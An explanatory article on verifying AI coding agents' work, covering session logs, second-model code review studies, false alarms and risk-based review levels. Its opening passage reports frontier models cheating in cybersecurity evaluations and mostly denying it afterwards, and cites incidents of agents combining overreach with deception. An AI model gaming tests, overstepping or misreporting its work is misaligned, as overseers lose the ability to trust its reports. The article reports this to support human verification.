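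An agent's report of its own work can be dishonest as well as mistaken. In July, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, described cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of 475 cybersecurity runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When asked afterwards, most of the models would not admit any wrongdoing. These were hacking exercises, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary coding, but the results show why asking the agent "did you change any tests?" is a weak check.

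The session log is better evidence because the harness records each command and its output. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception and five in which the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively erased evidence from its transcript or other logs in any of the incidents.

The agent's summary is still useful as a list of claims to check. For "all tests pass", the reviewer can find the last test command in the log and see whether it covered the whole suite and ran after the final edit. Running the suite again in a clean environment gives stronger evidence. For "updated all callers", the reviewer can search the code for calls to the changed function, which takes a few seconds.

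### What a second model catches

A second model can review the change before a person does, or alongside them. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) tested this on 174 real pull requests from Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best systems, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, found about a third of the bugs and nearly half of the most serious ones. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a reviewer can write mostly useful comments and still miss most of the bugs.

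Finding even a third of the bugs is valuable, because the projects had merged all of these changes without anyone catching them. But the test included only bugs that a model judged detectable from the code, which makes it easier. Pereira and colleagues conclude that such tools should assist human reviewers and not decide what gets merged. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), current tools found about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

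False alarms are the main drawback of automated review. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra review short Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, all of which passed the tests Haiku could see. Dong then used hidden tests to identify the faulty functions. One review caught 10.7% of them. Eight reviews caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

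If 10 changes in every 100 were faulty, eight readings at those rates would flag three faulty changes and about 14 correct ones, so the reviewer would spend most of the time on false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models often say correct code fails its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March, Anthropic reports a much better result for its own product, with engineers marking fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. The tool uses several agents and tries to verify each suspected bug before reporting it, which may explain part of the difference. But an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it, and Anthropic gives no figure for the bugs the tool misses. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average, and the tool does not approve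 changes.

Dong's results also support restating the required behaviour, since reviewers cannot reliably detect departures from an unwritten requirement. Three groups of reviewing models all missed 57 of the faulty functions. For 44 of these, two models later judged that the written specification did not settle what the function should do.

### Whether a different model has different blind spots

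A different model seems to miss many of the same errors as the first, but not all of them. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

This does not prove that the variety helped, because Claude plus GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer than Claude. The overlap between reviews is more direct evidence. Two reviews by the same model shared about 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. Adding a review by a lightweight model from another company was no better than adding a second review by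 Claude.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 116 programming puzzles to Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each model then reviewed its own solutions and the other's without running them, and could rewrite the code it reviewed.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
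| Codex | Codex | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

A weaker reviewer did more harm than good to a stronger author's work. Even after Claude reviewed them, Codex's solutions did slightly worse than Claude's did alone, and they cost about twice as much per puzzle. These were single-file puzzles, so the exact gains may not apply to a large change, but every pairing of author and reviewer broke some correct solutions. It is therefore safer to have a second model report problems than edit the code, and to rerun the tests after each fix.

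When AI reviews an agent's pull request on GitHub, the reviewer is usually the same product that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 208,145 agent-written pull requests that had a review by the product that wrote them and 45,269 that had one by a different product.

For a multi-file change, what the second model can read probably matters as much as which model it is. One that receives only the diff cannot find the five missing callers. A useful request gives it the whole repository and the restated behaviour, leaves out the author's summary, and asks for specifics:

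```
Review this branch against main. Do not edit anything.
Required: room_price() takes a currency, with no default.
Prices in pounds must not change.
For each problem, give the file, the line and an input that fails.
Also list every use of room_price() that this branch leaves alone.
```

An input that makes the code fail is the most useful item, because the reviewer can run the code on it and find out within a minute whether the problem is real.

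### How much review a change needs

Few people will go through all seven steps for a spelling correction. How much review a change gets should depend on whether the team can undo it, whether tests run the affected code, how many places it affects, and how much harm a mistake would do. The table applies these criteria to four possible changes to the booking service. The review levels are a judgement, because the studies above measure what reviews find, not how much review is enough.

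| Change | Can the team undo it? | Tests | Places | Harm if wrong | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on the settings page | Yes | Hardly matter | 1 | Slight | Read the diff and open the page |
| Renaming an internal function | Yes | Run nearly every caller | 12 | A page crashes | Search for the old name, read the test changes, run the full checks |
| Adding a currency to `room_price` | The code, but not payments already taken | Miss five callers | 14 | Customers pay the wrong amount | All seven steps and a second model |
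| Moving payment records to a new table | Only from a backup | Use invented data | 20 | Lost payment records | All seven steps, a second person, and a rehearsal on a copy of the data |

The strictest factor should set the level of review, because an average would hide some serious risks. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have stopped its login system from working. The change affected one place and was easy to read, but the potential harm alone justified a full review.

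Test coverage is the factor people are most likely to overestimate, given how few changed lines the existing Python tests ran. A coverage tool can show whether the tests run a given caller. If they don't, the reviewer should treat it as untested, however many tests the project has.

The team can also reduce the risk of the change instead of adding more review. Writing a test for each of the five missed callers takes less time than checking them by hand after every later change. Releasing the euro prices to staff accounts first limits the harm from a mistake, and a switch that returns everyone to pounds makes the change easier to undo. The agent can write the tests and the switch, but the reviewer should check that each new test fails when its caller leaves out the currency.
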